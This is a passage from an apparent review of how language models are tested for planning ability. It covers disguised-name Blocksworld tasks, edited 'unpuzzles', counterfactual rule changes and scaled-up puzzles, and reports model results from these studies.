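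## Familiar planning tasks with the names disguised

Most researchers cannot choose what text a language model is trained on, but they can change the test. The simplest change is to give a known task new names while keeping its structure and solution, which produces a disguised task. Kosoy and colleagues did this by replacing "blicket" with "Zerpda". It is hard to be sure that new names change nothing else in a story about children and boxes. Computer scientists avoid this problem by using formal planning tasks, in which names are only labels.

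### How a planning task is written

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define a planning task by its initial state, its goal and the available actions. A state is a set of facts, such as "block C is on block A", and any fact outside the set is false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can perform it. It also has add effects, which it makes true, and delete effects, which it makes false. If the current state s contains all the preconditions of action a, then performing a leads to a new state:

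s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action removes its delete effects from the state and adds its add effects. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that leads to a state containing every fact in the goal. Researchers usually write these tasks in PDDL, a notation that validators such as VAL can read.

In Blocksworld, a hand that can hold one block at a time performs four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

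| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds x | All three preconditions |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | Both preconditions |
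| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, y is clear | All three preconditions |

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three blocks. Block C starts on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The hand cannot pick up A while C is on it, so it must first put C on the table, then A on C, and finally B on A. Stacking B on A before A is on C would be a mistake, because the hand could not move A with B on top of it.

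The table below shows the task and its solution, first in plain words and then with every name replaced by a nonsense string. The blocks A, B and C become k7, m2 and r5.

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | C is on A; A and B are on the table; B and C are clear; the hand is empty | tisk r5 k7; quif k7; quif m2; nolp m2; nolp r5; wex |
| Goal | A is on C; B is on A | tisk k7 r5; tisk m2 k7 |
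| Step 1 | Unstack C from A | pabz r5 k7 |
| Step 2 | Put down C | zemi r5 |
| Step 3 | Pick up A | vokt k7 |
| Step 4 | Stack A on C | drul k7 r5 |
| Step 5 | Pick up B | vokt m2 |
| Step 6 | Stack B on A | drul m2 k7 |

The disguised rules have the same form as the plain ones. For example, pabz x y requires tisk x y, nolp x and wex. It makes all three false and makes nolp y and jarm x true, where jarm x means holding x. Someone who has never heard of Blocksworld could solve the task by working backwards, without knowing what the strings mean. Only drul can produce tisk k7 r5, and it requires jarm k7. Producing jarm k7 takes vokt k7, which requires nolp k7, and the initial state lacks it. The action pabz r5 k7 supplies nolp k7 but removes wex, which vokt also needs, and zemi r5 restores it. The first four steps of the plan are therefore pabz, zemi, vokt and drul, in that order.

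Disguising the names in a planning task controls for solutions based on word associations. A model trained on many texts about stacking blocks may write "put down C" after "unstack C from A" because such phrases often occur together, but it has learned no such association for invented words like "pabz" and "zemi". *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares the method to the wug test, in which children form the plural of an invented noun, showing that they know the rule and have not just memorised the word.

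The disguise also prevents a model from relying on general know-how, such as the fact that a block under another block is hard to pick up. This makes it stricter in one respect than the animal tests, where a naive subject may know how objects behave. However, a disguised task has no structural novelty, because it connects states, actions and goals in the same way as the original. A model that recognises the structure can still use a stored solution.

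### Mystery Blocksworld and the collapse of early models

Drew McDermott introduced disguised tasks to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowledge of particular domains, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). Classical planners, which search systematically through possible actions, treat names as arbitrary labels, so disguising the names does not affect them.

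Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University applied the idea to language models in PlanBench, a collection of test tasks. The group argued that on everyday tasks nobody could tell whether a model was planning or retrieving what it knew about the world. PlanBench therefore includes Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics, each in plain form and in two disguised forms, one with misleading words and one with random strings. In Mystery Blocksworld, the misleading version of Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early report on the results, explains that the group wanted to compare scores on the disguised and plain tasks, so it disguised Blocksworld instead of reusing McDermott's Mystery domain.

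The prompt states all the rules in the new vocabulary, so the model needs no outside information. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 plain tasks, but only one task with misleading words and none with random strings. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 plain tasks, 26 with misleading words and 12 with random strings. An example that wrote out the state before and after every action raised the number solved with misleading words to 54. Of 50 people who each tried one plain task, 39 found a valid plan. The researchers did not give people the disguised tasks.

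Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's plans were useful as drafts. They took the plans GPT-4 produced from prompts with one worked example, including invalid plans, and gave them to LPG, a program that starts from a draft plan and repairs it. On plain Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps starting from an empty plan and 8.9 starting from GPT-4's draft. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's drafts did not help, and the average was 16.1. The researchers also had a validator point out the errors in GPT-4's plans and let it try again up to 15 times. GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 plain tasks it had first failed, but only 5 of 50 disguised ones.

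The next generation of models did no better on disguised tasks. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that LLaMA 3.1 405B had the best score among ordinary language models on the plain tasks, 62.6%, but that none of these models reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not attempt the disguised tasks because its safety filter classed them as possibly dangerous. Presumably the filter reacted to words like "attack" and "pain", so misleading vocabulary can cause failures unrelated to planning.

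### "Approximate retrieval"

Kambhampati's group describes what these models do as approximate retrieval. A language model produces something similar to what it has read, which may or may not be right, whereas a database returns exactly what someone stored in it. In planning, the model would produce a sequence that resembles known plans without checking that each action is possible. Approximate retrieval is close to task recall. The group argues that new names should not affect a system that reasons from preconditions and effects, so a model that fails when the names change must have been relying on the names.

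LPG's results fit this account, because GPT-4's drafts were useful only when the words were familiar. Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) give more direct evidence in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. They fine-tuned a model on planning tasks and tested it on disguised Blocksworld. It produced no valid plans, and it tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with the original Blocksworld actions. The names of those actions were not in the disguised description, so they must have come from training. As the researchers note, an optimist could say that the model had recognised the task, but any such recognition did not lead to a valid plan.

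The argument's weak point is its assumption that names don't affect reasoning. They don't affect a classical planner because programmers build it that way. But people who have to keep a dozen rules in mind may reason well about blocks and badly about "nolp" and "wex". The 2023 study doesn't show whether they do, because it tested people only on tasks with undisguised names.

In 2024 the group tried to separate vocabulary from planning by adding definitions to the prompt, such as "harmony" for an empty hand and "attack" for picking up a block. They suggested that the model translate the task, solve it and translate the answer back. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised tasks, compared with about 35% of the plain ones. The definitions should have closed most of that gap if the unfamiliar words were the only obstacle. But translating in both directions is extra work, and GPT-4 was not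 trained to reason at length before answering.

### Reasoning models recover part of the loss

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers). It solved 97.8% of the 600 plain Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks. Kambhampati's group called it an approximate reasoner and described its predecessors as approximate retrievers.

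Mystery Blocksworld had been public since 2022, so o1-preview might have learned that disguise in training. To check, the group created a new disguise from random strings, and the model solved 37.3% of the problems. The lower score may mean that familiarity with the old disguise had helped. However, the group also changed the prompt format, and random strings may be harder to handle than words. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), by the same group, reports a similar drop in Logistics, from 94% on the plain tasks to 52% on newly disguised ones.

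Even 37.3% is hard to explain by retrieval that depends on wording, since nobody had published those strings. But o1-preview was unreliable on longer tasks, solving 23.6% of 110 plain Blocksworld tasks that needed at least 20 steps.

### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, matching the competition's range of sizes. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some tasks have plans of over 1,000 steps.

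Each model received the PDDL files for the task, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt, without tools, and VAL checked its plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They then repeated the experiment with all the names of actions, facts and objects replaced by random strings.

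Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 plain tasks, ahead of the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which solved 234. With the names disguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 and the planner still solved 234. The table shows how many tasks each of three models solved in each domain, first plain and then disguised. The second column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the disguised domain in its written reasoning.

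| Domain (45 tasks each) | Identified by Gemini 3.1 Pro? | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern) | Yes | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Yes | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | Never | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
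| Miconic (running a lift) | Never | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | Never | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | Never | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| All 360 tasks | | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 | 157 → 93 |

Disguising the names reduced the number of tasks solved by 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 25.9% for GPT-5 and 40.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20 plain tasks and no disguised ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either. The collapse of early models on disguised tasks was therefore not a permanent limit of language models. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can solve such tasks without relying on the meaning of the words, although familiar words still help.

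New tasks and new names rule out recall of a published answer, but the domains are not new, because all eight come from a public competition. A model may have been trained on tasks from them, and such training can produce high scores on new tasks in familiar domains without any ability to plan elsewhere, as Belcamino and colleagues' small fine-tuned model showed.

### Recognising a disguised task from its structure

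Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it sometimes recognized the domain despite the disguised names. In Sokoban, for example, every word in the description was a random string, but the model worked out from the rules that something was pushing boxes around a grid, and it named the game. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never identified the other four domains. Once a model has identified a domain, it can use whatever it has learned about it, so success on the four domains it recognized may be partly task recall.

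In the four domains that the model never identified, it lost only 7 of 141 tasks, four in Childsnack and one each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. It should have done badly in these domains if its high score depended on recognition. Corrêa and colleagues infer that its ability is not reducible to recalling domains. The result is good evidence against the idea that the model has to name a domain before it can retrieve what it knows about it.

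Recognition may still have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the four domains that it identified, it also had a net loss of seven tasks out of 104, but the other models' scores suggest that a disguise does more damage in those domains. GPT-5 fell from 73 solved tasks to 43 there, a loss of 41%, compared with 17% in the other four. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% in those domains and 24% in the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro may instead have avoided a similar drop because it is the stronger model.

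Each model also had one attempt per task, so small differences in the table, such as a loss of one task, could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with the names disguised than with the original names, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 Spanner tasks with the names disguised, up from 31.

A model may also recognise a task without saying so. The researchers looked for recognition in the written reasoning, but a model could use what it learned from lift problems without mentioning a lift. That knowledge might be more general than a remembered domain, such as the idea that fetching and delivering things one at a time often works. Whether using it counts as task recall is as debatable as the case of the traveller's adapter, compared earlier with the box task.

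A model can also solve a disguised task by using a general strategy it has memorised. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This strategy always works, takes at most four actions per block, and never requires the model to compare alternatives, although the model must keep track of which blocks are clear. It produces the six-step plan in the three-block example, so a correct answer there could come from a memorised procedure or from working backwards from the goal. A model would be doing online planning if it devised the strategy from the disguised rules, because it would have to work out what the actions lead to, but not if it recognised Blocksworld and remembered the strategy.

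Simple procedures may also explain some of the model's success in the domains it did not identify. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 disguised tasks in the unidentified domains, and 84 of them came from these two. In Rovers, where several vehicles must divide different jobs among themselves, it solved only 15 of 45, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu.

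The type of disguise also affects recognition. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, 300 four-block tasks in many vocabularies. When the names were random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld, translated the strings back, and solved 65% of the tasks after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. In the main set of word-based disguises, the researchers saw no sign of recognition, and successful answers typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. They suspect that QwQ-32B was trained on a version of Mystery Blocksworld. Random strings, which Corrêa and colleagues also used, may therefore hide a task less well than misleading words.

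### Harder to plan or harder to read?

Misleading words have a different drawback, because a model's score can depend on which words are chosen. QwQ-32B solved 96% of the plain tasks. With unrelated real words, its score on a fixed set of 300 tasks ranged from 5%, when "pick up" became "plant" and "put down" became "harvest", to 48%, when they became "whisper" and "banish". It did worst when the words suggested another coherent activity. The tasks' structure and rules were identical, so the difference cannot measure how hard the tasks were to plan.

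Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the ordinary meanings interfere, because the model has to stop treating "harvest" as harvesting. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the model solved only 29% of problems with invented words such as "flixate" and "grample", which have no ordinary meaning. This was close to the 27% it solved with a coherent cooking vocabulary. Unfamiliar words seem to cause difficulty even when they are not misleading. Some attempts may also have ended before the model found a plan, since the researchers capped each run at 24,576 tokens.

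Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 short Blocksworld tasks with none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless strings. The model solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of the tasks, respectively. It always attempted a plan, and the additional failures came from malformed actions and actions with unmet preconditions.

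With only 40 tasks, the estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 52% to 80% for the plain version and 26% to 55% for the fully disguised one. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary, since the tasks and their shortest solutions never changed. That conclusion about the cause follows, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. A malformed action suggests trouble reading or writing the notation. An impossible action could result from misreading a rule, from losing track of the state, or from writing a familiar-looking sequence without checking it, which is what approximate retrieval predicts.

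Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks than on plain ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. This would be expected if it had to keep looking up what each string stood for. Large tasks leave fewer tokens for such work, so a model could fail a large disguised task even if it could plan the same task in familiar words. A fall from 245 to 231, or from 205 to 152, may therefore reflect both the loss of remembered solutions and the difficulty of reading the disguised text. Similar extra demands also complicate tests that change the rules of a familiar puzzle.

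Researchers could separate failures of comprehension from failures of planning by testing comprehension directly. PlanBench includes tasks in which the model predicts the result of a given sequence of actions or checks whether a proposed plan works. A model that answers these correctly in the disguised vocabulary but still cannot find a plan has a problem with planning. If a model gets the result of a single action wrong, its failure to find a plan is weak evidence about whether it could plan a task that it understood.

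## Familiar puzzles with the rules or size changed

A disguised task keeps its old solution, so a model that recognises the task under its new names can still pass by recall. Researchers can instead use a changed-rule variant, which keeps the familiar wording but alters the task so that the remembered solution is wrong. Boeckle and colleagues tested their crows this way by making the stick, which had earned the most food in training, the wrong tool in every trial.

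### A river crossing with a larger boat

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles slightly to make each answer obvious. In one of the originals, Alex (90 kg), Brook (80 kg), Chris (60 kg) and Dusty (40 kg) must cross a river with 20 kg of supplies in a boat that carries 100 kg. Only Chris and Dusty can share the boat, so they must bring it back for the others. They cross together, Dusty returns, Alex crosses alone, and Chris returns. Repeating these four crossings with Brook and the supplies in Alex's place gets them over. Chris and Dusty then cross together, for a minimum of nine crossings.

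In the edited version, the boat can carry 300 kg. The people and supplies together weigh 290 kg, so one crossing is enough. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate how often three kinds of subject might give each answer.

| Answer | Works from the stated rules | Recalls the old solution | Has not understood the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (correct) | 90% | 5% | 20% |
| Nine (remembered) | 1% | 85% | 5% |
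| Anything else | 9% | 10% | 75% |

With these figures, the answer "nine" is 85 times as likely from a subject that relies on recall as from one that works from the stated rules, and 17 times as likely as from one that misunderstands the puzzle. This is because nothing in the edited puzzle leads to that number. Any other wrong answer is about as likely from a subject that works from the rules as from one that recalls, and mostly suggests that the subject misunderstood the text. A researcher who reports only the percentage of correct answers cannot distinguish these two kinds of error.

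Real answers can be harder to classify. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights correctly and noted that 290 kg was within the limit, but then claimed that the group could not cross together because the boat held only 300 kg. It answered "five" and gave a plan in which the two lightest people cross, one returns, the two heaviest cross, the other light person returns, and the light pair crosses again. This is the standard solution to a different puzzle, in which four people with one torch cross a bridge in pairs, except that the two lightest people replace the two fastest walkers. The model may have recalled the wrong puzzle. Malek and colleagues describe a similar case in which OpenAI's o1 answered an edited puzzle about socks with the solution to another sock puzzle. A scorer has to read the whole solution to detect this kind of error.

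The correct answer is only weak evidence of planning, since the model just has to compare 290 with 300. The edited puzzle tests whether the model can set aside a stored solution. To test planning, a changed-rule variant must also require a new plan that is not obvious.

### What models did with 97 trivialised puzzles

Malek and colleagues call their edited puzzles "unpuzzles". They gave ten models both the original puzzles and the easier unpuzzles, and four people marked the answers. Every model did worse on the unpuzzles. Scores fell from 79.4% to 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 75.3% to 19.6% for GPT-4o, from 86.7% to 59.8% for o1, and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model.

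For eight of the models, the markers also looked for steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle. The table gives the results for five of these models, as the number of puzzles out of 97.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, with almost the whole old solution | Wrong, with parts of it | Wrong, with no trace of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 31 | 32 | 15 |
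| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| o1 | 58 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 20 | 10 | 6 |

Most of the wrong answers included remembered material (32 of 39 for o1), and so did some correct ones. One original puzzle concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and a proof using remainders shows that they can never all become the same colour. The edited version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, so the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and turn maroon. o1 correctly answered that they could all match, but it reached that answer by working through the remainders from the old proof and never mentioned pairing them off.

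The researchers selected puzzles that would make recall override the stated rules, so these percentages do not show how often this happens in general. Their instructions were to choose puzzles that all the models knew, and to keep editing them if large models did not fall back on the original solution.

The researchers then checked whether the familiar wording was responsible. They rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles, changing the setting but keeping the logic. For example, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten version. GPT-4o's score rose from 33% to 52%, and o1's rose from 50% to 59%.

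The familiar wording explains only part of the loss. o1 had solved 77% of the 64 original puzzles, so it regained 9 of the 27 points it had lost on the edited ones when they were reworded. o1 may still have recognised some puzzles, or some of the "trivial" items may have been harder or less clear than intended. The comparison also favours the rewritten items, because the researchers used o1 and a Gemini Flash model to write them and kept a version only if the model that wrote it could solve it.

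On these 64 items, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the unpuzzles. The old solution therefore already had less influence on o3, the strongest of these models, although o3 still lost 13 points on the full set.

### Number bases, compass directions and altered alphabets

Earlier studies changed the rules without trying to make the task easier. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of background conditions, or "world". In ordinary arithmetic, w includes the use of base 10. The researchers changed w and kept the rest of the task. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, which has no digit 9. A subject with a general method for addition should manage both, while one that has mostly stored base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9.

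Wu and colleagues built 11 pairs of tasks, each with a familiar version and a version with changed rules, and gave them to GPT-4 and three other models of that time. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It judged whether a chess opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy under the normal rules and 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places, where guessing would give 50%. It placed all the objects in a room correctly in 98% of cases with the usual compass directions and in 9% when the researchers rotated the directions by 180 degrees.

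The researchers added simpler questions to check whether the models understood the new rule. GPT-4 gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, and it stated the new chess positions and compass directions correctly every time. Overlooking the instructions therefore does not fully explain its failures on the main tasks.

The altered tasks may still have been harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 sums have more digits on average, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. But GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 but rarely used, whereas programmers often use bases 8 and 16. This suggests that familiarity mattered. GPT-4 also scored far above zero in the unfamiliar bases, and the researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

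Wu and colleagues expected people to cope with such changes given enough time, but did not test this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested it for analogies. A 2023 study had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at problems such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem with an altered alphabet, in which some letters had swapped places or symbols had replaced the letters. If m and t swap places, the letter after s is m, so the correct answer is pqrm instead of the remembered pqrt.

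*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell's essay on her NeurIPS 2025 talk, reports that people solved the problems with an altered alphabet about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Although the new alphabet does not make the problems much harder for people, it could make them harder for a language model, which was trained on text that contains the usual alphabet countless times and has to look up every letter in the new one.

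### One new sentence in a planning task

None of these studies asked for a plan. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of planning tasks by adding one sentence to each. They wrote 100 such sentences for Blocksworld and 100 for a game about finding a coin in a house, and matched each sentence to a suitable problem.

In one example, a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block is on the table, and the goal is to reverse the red and blue blocks. The usual plan has four steps: unstack red, put it down, pick up blue, and stack it on red. Adding any one of four sentences to the puzzle makes this plan wrong. The first states that all three blocks start on the table, which leaves only the last two steps. The second changes the goal to having all the blocks on the table, which leaves only the first two. The third requires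 the yellow block to move immediately after the red one, so the plan grows to six steps. The fourth forbids stacks of more than one block, so no plan exists.

Huang and colleagues first posted the study in October 2025 and later added newer models. The table gives the percentage of Blocksworld problems for which a model wrote a valid plan, first without the added sentence and then with it. Each set has 100 problems.

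| Model | 2 to 15 blocks | 50 blocks | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 42 | 88 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92 → 48 | 68 → 25 | 33 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 44 → 31 | 24 → 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 4 → 3 | 10 → 4 |

The researchers summarise the effect as a halving of performance. Gemini 3 Flash's performance fell by 40% on the smaller problems, 57% with 50 blocks and 72% with disguised names.

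A model could fail by ignoring the added sentence and producing the familiar plan, or by trying to follow the sentence and making a mistake. The researchers found errors of both kinds, including plans that broke the new rule and plans that broke the ordinary rules of Blocksworld, but the percentages in the table do not separate the two kinds.

A plan validator could check every failed plan again against the original problem. If a plan fails with the added sentence but works without it, the model has solved the original problem. A plan that fails both checks is an ordinary error. Solving the original problem would be weaker evidence of recall than the answer "nine" in the river puzzle, because a model could also solve it by online planning after leaving out the added sentence.

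Huang and colleagues also had the models translate each problem into PDDL, the planning notation, so that a classical planner could search for the solution. Gemini 3 Flash then reached 76% on the problems with added sentences when it could write the new rule as an edit to the original translation and correct faulty code. The planner applies rules exactly as written, so most of the remaining failures probably came from the translation. Many of the model's failures when it planned by itself may also have come from misunderstanding the new sentence. But writing PDDL is also difficult, and a model could misstate in code a rule that it would follow correctly in a plan.

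Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 date from late 2025, so these results do not show whether the effect persists in the stronger models of 2026. The narrower gap for o3 on the unpuzzles suggests that the effect may shrink, but those puzzles need almost no planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on disguised tasks, but this is not evidence either way because the disguise leaves the solutions unchanged.

### Longer puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

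Researchers can also make a familiar puzzle larger. A memorized answer to the small version then no longer works, but a memorized method may. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. One short rule solves every size: move everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the rest on top of it. A model that has learned this rule from its training text can write out hundreds of correct moves without comparing alternatives, so a long solution shows careful execution but not necessarily planning.

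In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on larger and larger versions of four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, Blocksworld, and a river crossing in which nobody may be with another person's agent unless their own agent is present. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy collapsed. The models could produce long runs of correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet they made mistakes early in river crossings with much shorter solutions. Three people and their agents need only 11 crossings in a two-person boat, about a third of the moves needed for a five-disk tower.

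Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen fewer examples of the river crossing puzzle, because versions with more than a few people are rare online. This would be consistent with task recall, but the puzzles also differ in other ways. A single rule generates every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas in the river crossing a player has to check who is on each bank after every trip. Counting both puzzles in the published training data of an open model would show whether the river crossing is rarer, but not whether rarity caused the errors.

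Critics soon objected to the experiment itself. The best-known reply listed the language model Claude Opus as an author alongside Alex Lawsen, and Lawrence Chan wrote another critique. Malek and colleagues summarise the objections as being that the experiment included unsolvable problems and may not have allowed for limits on the length of a model's output. They add that the reply by Opus and Lawsen began as a joke but some of its points are legitimate.

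Six or more pairs cannot cross the river under these rules in a boat for three, so a model that fails to produce a solution has not shown any weakness. Tower of Hanoi solutions grow so quickly that they can exceed a model's output limit. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, the full list would take about 330,000 tokens, more than many models can write in one answer, so a model might know the method and still fail. Both objections weaken the evidence for a collapse on large puzzles, but they don't explain early mistakes in small crossings that have a solution.

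Later tests on other tasks also found that accuracy falls as problems grow. In one of Malek and colleagues' tasks, the model chooses which of four sets of values makes a logical formula true. One option is always right and the answer is a single letter, so unsolvable problems and long answers cannot explain failures, although a model could still run out of room for its reasoning. o3 chose correctly every time for the simplest formulas, but only 33% to 45% of the time for the most deeply nested ones, compared with 25% for guessing. In a travel-planning task, DeepSeek-R1 had five attempts at each problem. It found a valid route for 90% of problems when it had to visit five of ten cities, but for only 5% when it had to visit eight of twenty.

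The size at which performance falls has risen quickly. On Huang and colleagues' unaltered Blocksworld problems, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 91% to 44% when the number of blocks rose to 50, more than triple the previous maximum, while Gemini 3 Flash went only from 98% to 97%. Yet adding a one-sentence constraint to the smaller problems lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 39 percentage points. A stored strategy could produce this pattern. Putting every block on the table and rebuilding the towers works at any size, but fails if the yellow block has to move after the red one. The pattern would also appear if constraints were harder to handle than extra blocks.

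### Failure to understand the changed task

The main threat to the method is that a model may fail a changed task for reasons unrelated to planning. Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem with children, who may understand a story but fail a test about it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea to language models. An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that causes difficulty unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, asking a model to produce an answer demands more than comparing the probabilities it assigns to two given answers. Models did worse on the more demanding versions of the same tests, and the difference was largest for models with fewer weights and less training.

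One of Hu and Frank's tests used problems like the one about the bat and the ball, which have a tempting wrong answer. They sorted the models' written answers into correct, intuitive and neither, much as in the scoring of the river puzzle. They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct and intuitive answers. A researcher could do the same with "one" and "nine" crossings if the model's probabilities are available. This would show which answer has the higher probability, even if the model is bad at writing out solutions.

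A model that misunderstands a task can also appear to lack the ability being tested. In the n-back task, the subject sees letters one at a time and reports whether each matches the letter n places earlier. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did poorly at 2-back and 3-back, and concluded that it had a limited working memory, much like people. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the earlier letter they were using for comparison, so that each error showed which task they were doing. Qwen 1.5 14B named the correct letter every time in 1-back but only 9% of the time in 2-back, because it went on doing 1-back. Even with short practice sequences and corrections, it never gave two correct answers in a row in ten attempts. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99% on 2-back.

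These results make a remembered answer harder to interpret. Qwen carried on with an easier task than the one in its instructions, and a model that answers "nine" might similarly have missed the change in the boat's capacity. It might also have taken the change for a misprint and answered the puzzle it thought the user meant. To help distinguish these cases from recall that overrides a rule the model has understood, a researcher can ask how much the boat carries, how much the group weighs, and whether a particular crossing is allowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both weights correctly in its solution, so it had not simply misread them.

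A single question about the changed rule before the test is not enough for long plans. Gemma 2 27B began Hu and Lewis's 2-back task correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through. A model could similarly follow a changed rule for ten steps and then return to the familiar one. Recording where a plan first breaks the new rule would help show whether the model never applied the rule or lost track of it.

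Human baselines show whether a change makes a puzzle harder for people, but some tasks that are easy for people are hard for language models. Models are poor at counting letters in a passage, for example, partly because their input consists of tokens rather than letters. A researcher therefore also needs familiar items that place similar demands on the model. If a changed rule lengthens a plan from four steps to six, the right comparison is an unchanged problem that also takes six steps. Huang and colleagues' 50-block problems go further by showing that Gemini 3 Flash can write much longer plans when the rules are familiar.

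Worked examples can also clarify a task and raise scores considerably. With 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. But the examples also show the model how to solve the task, so the task is no longer new to it. For a planning test, it is safer to illustrate the rule without solving anything, for instance by showing one crossing that the boat's capacity allows and one that it does not.

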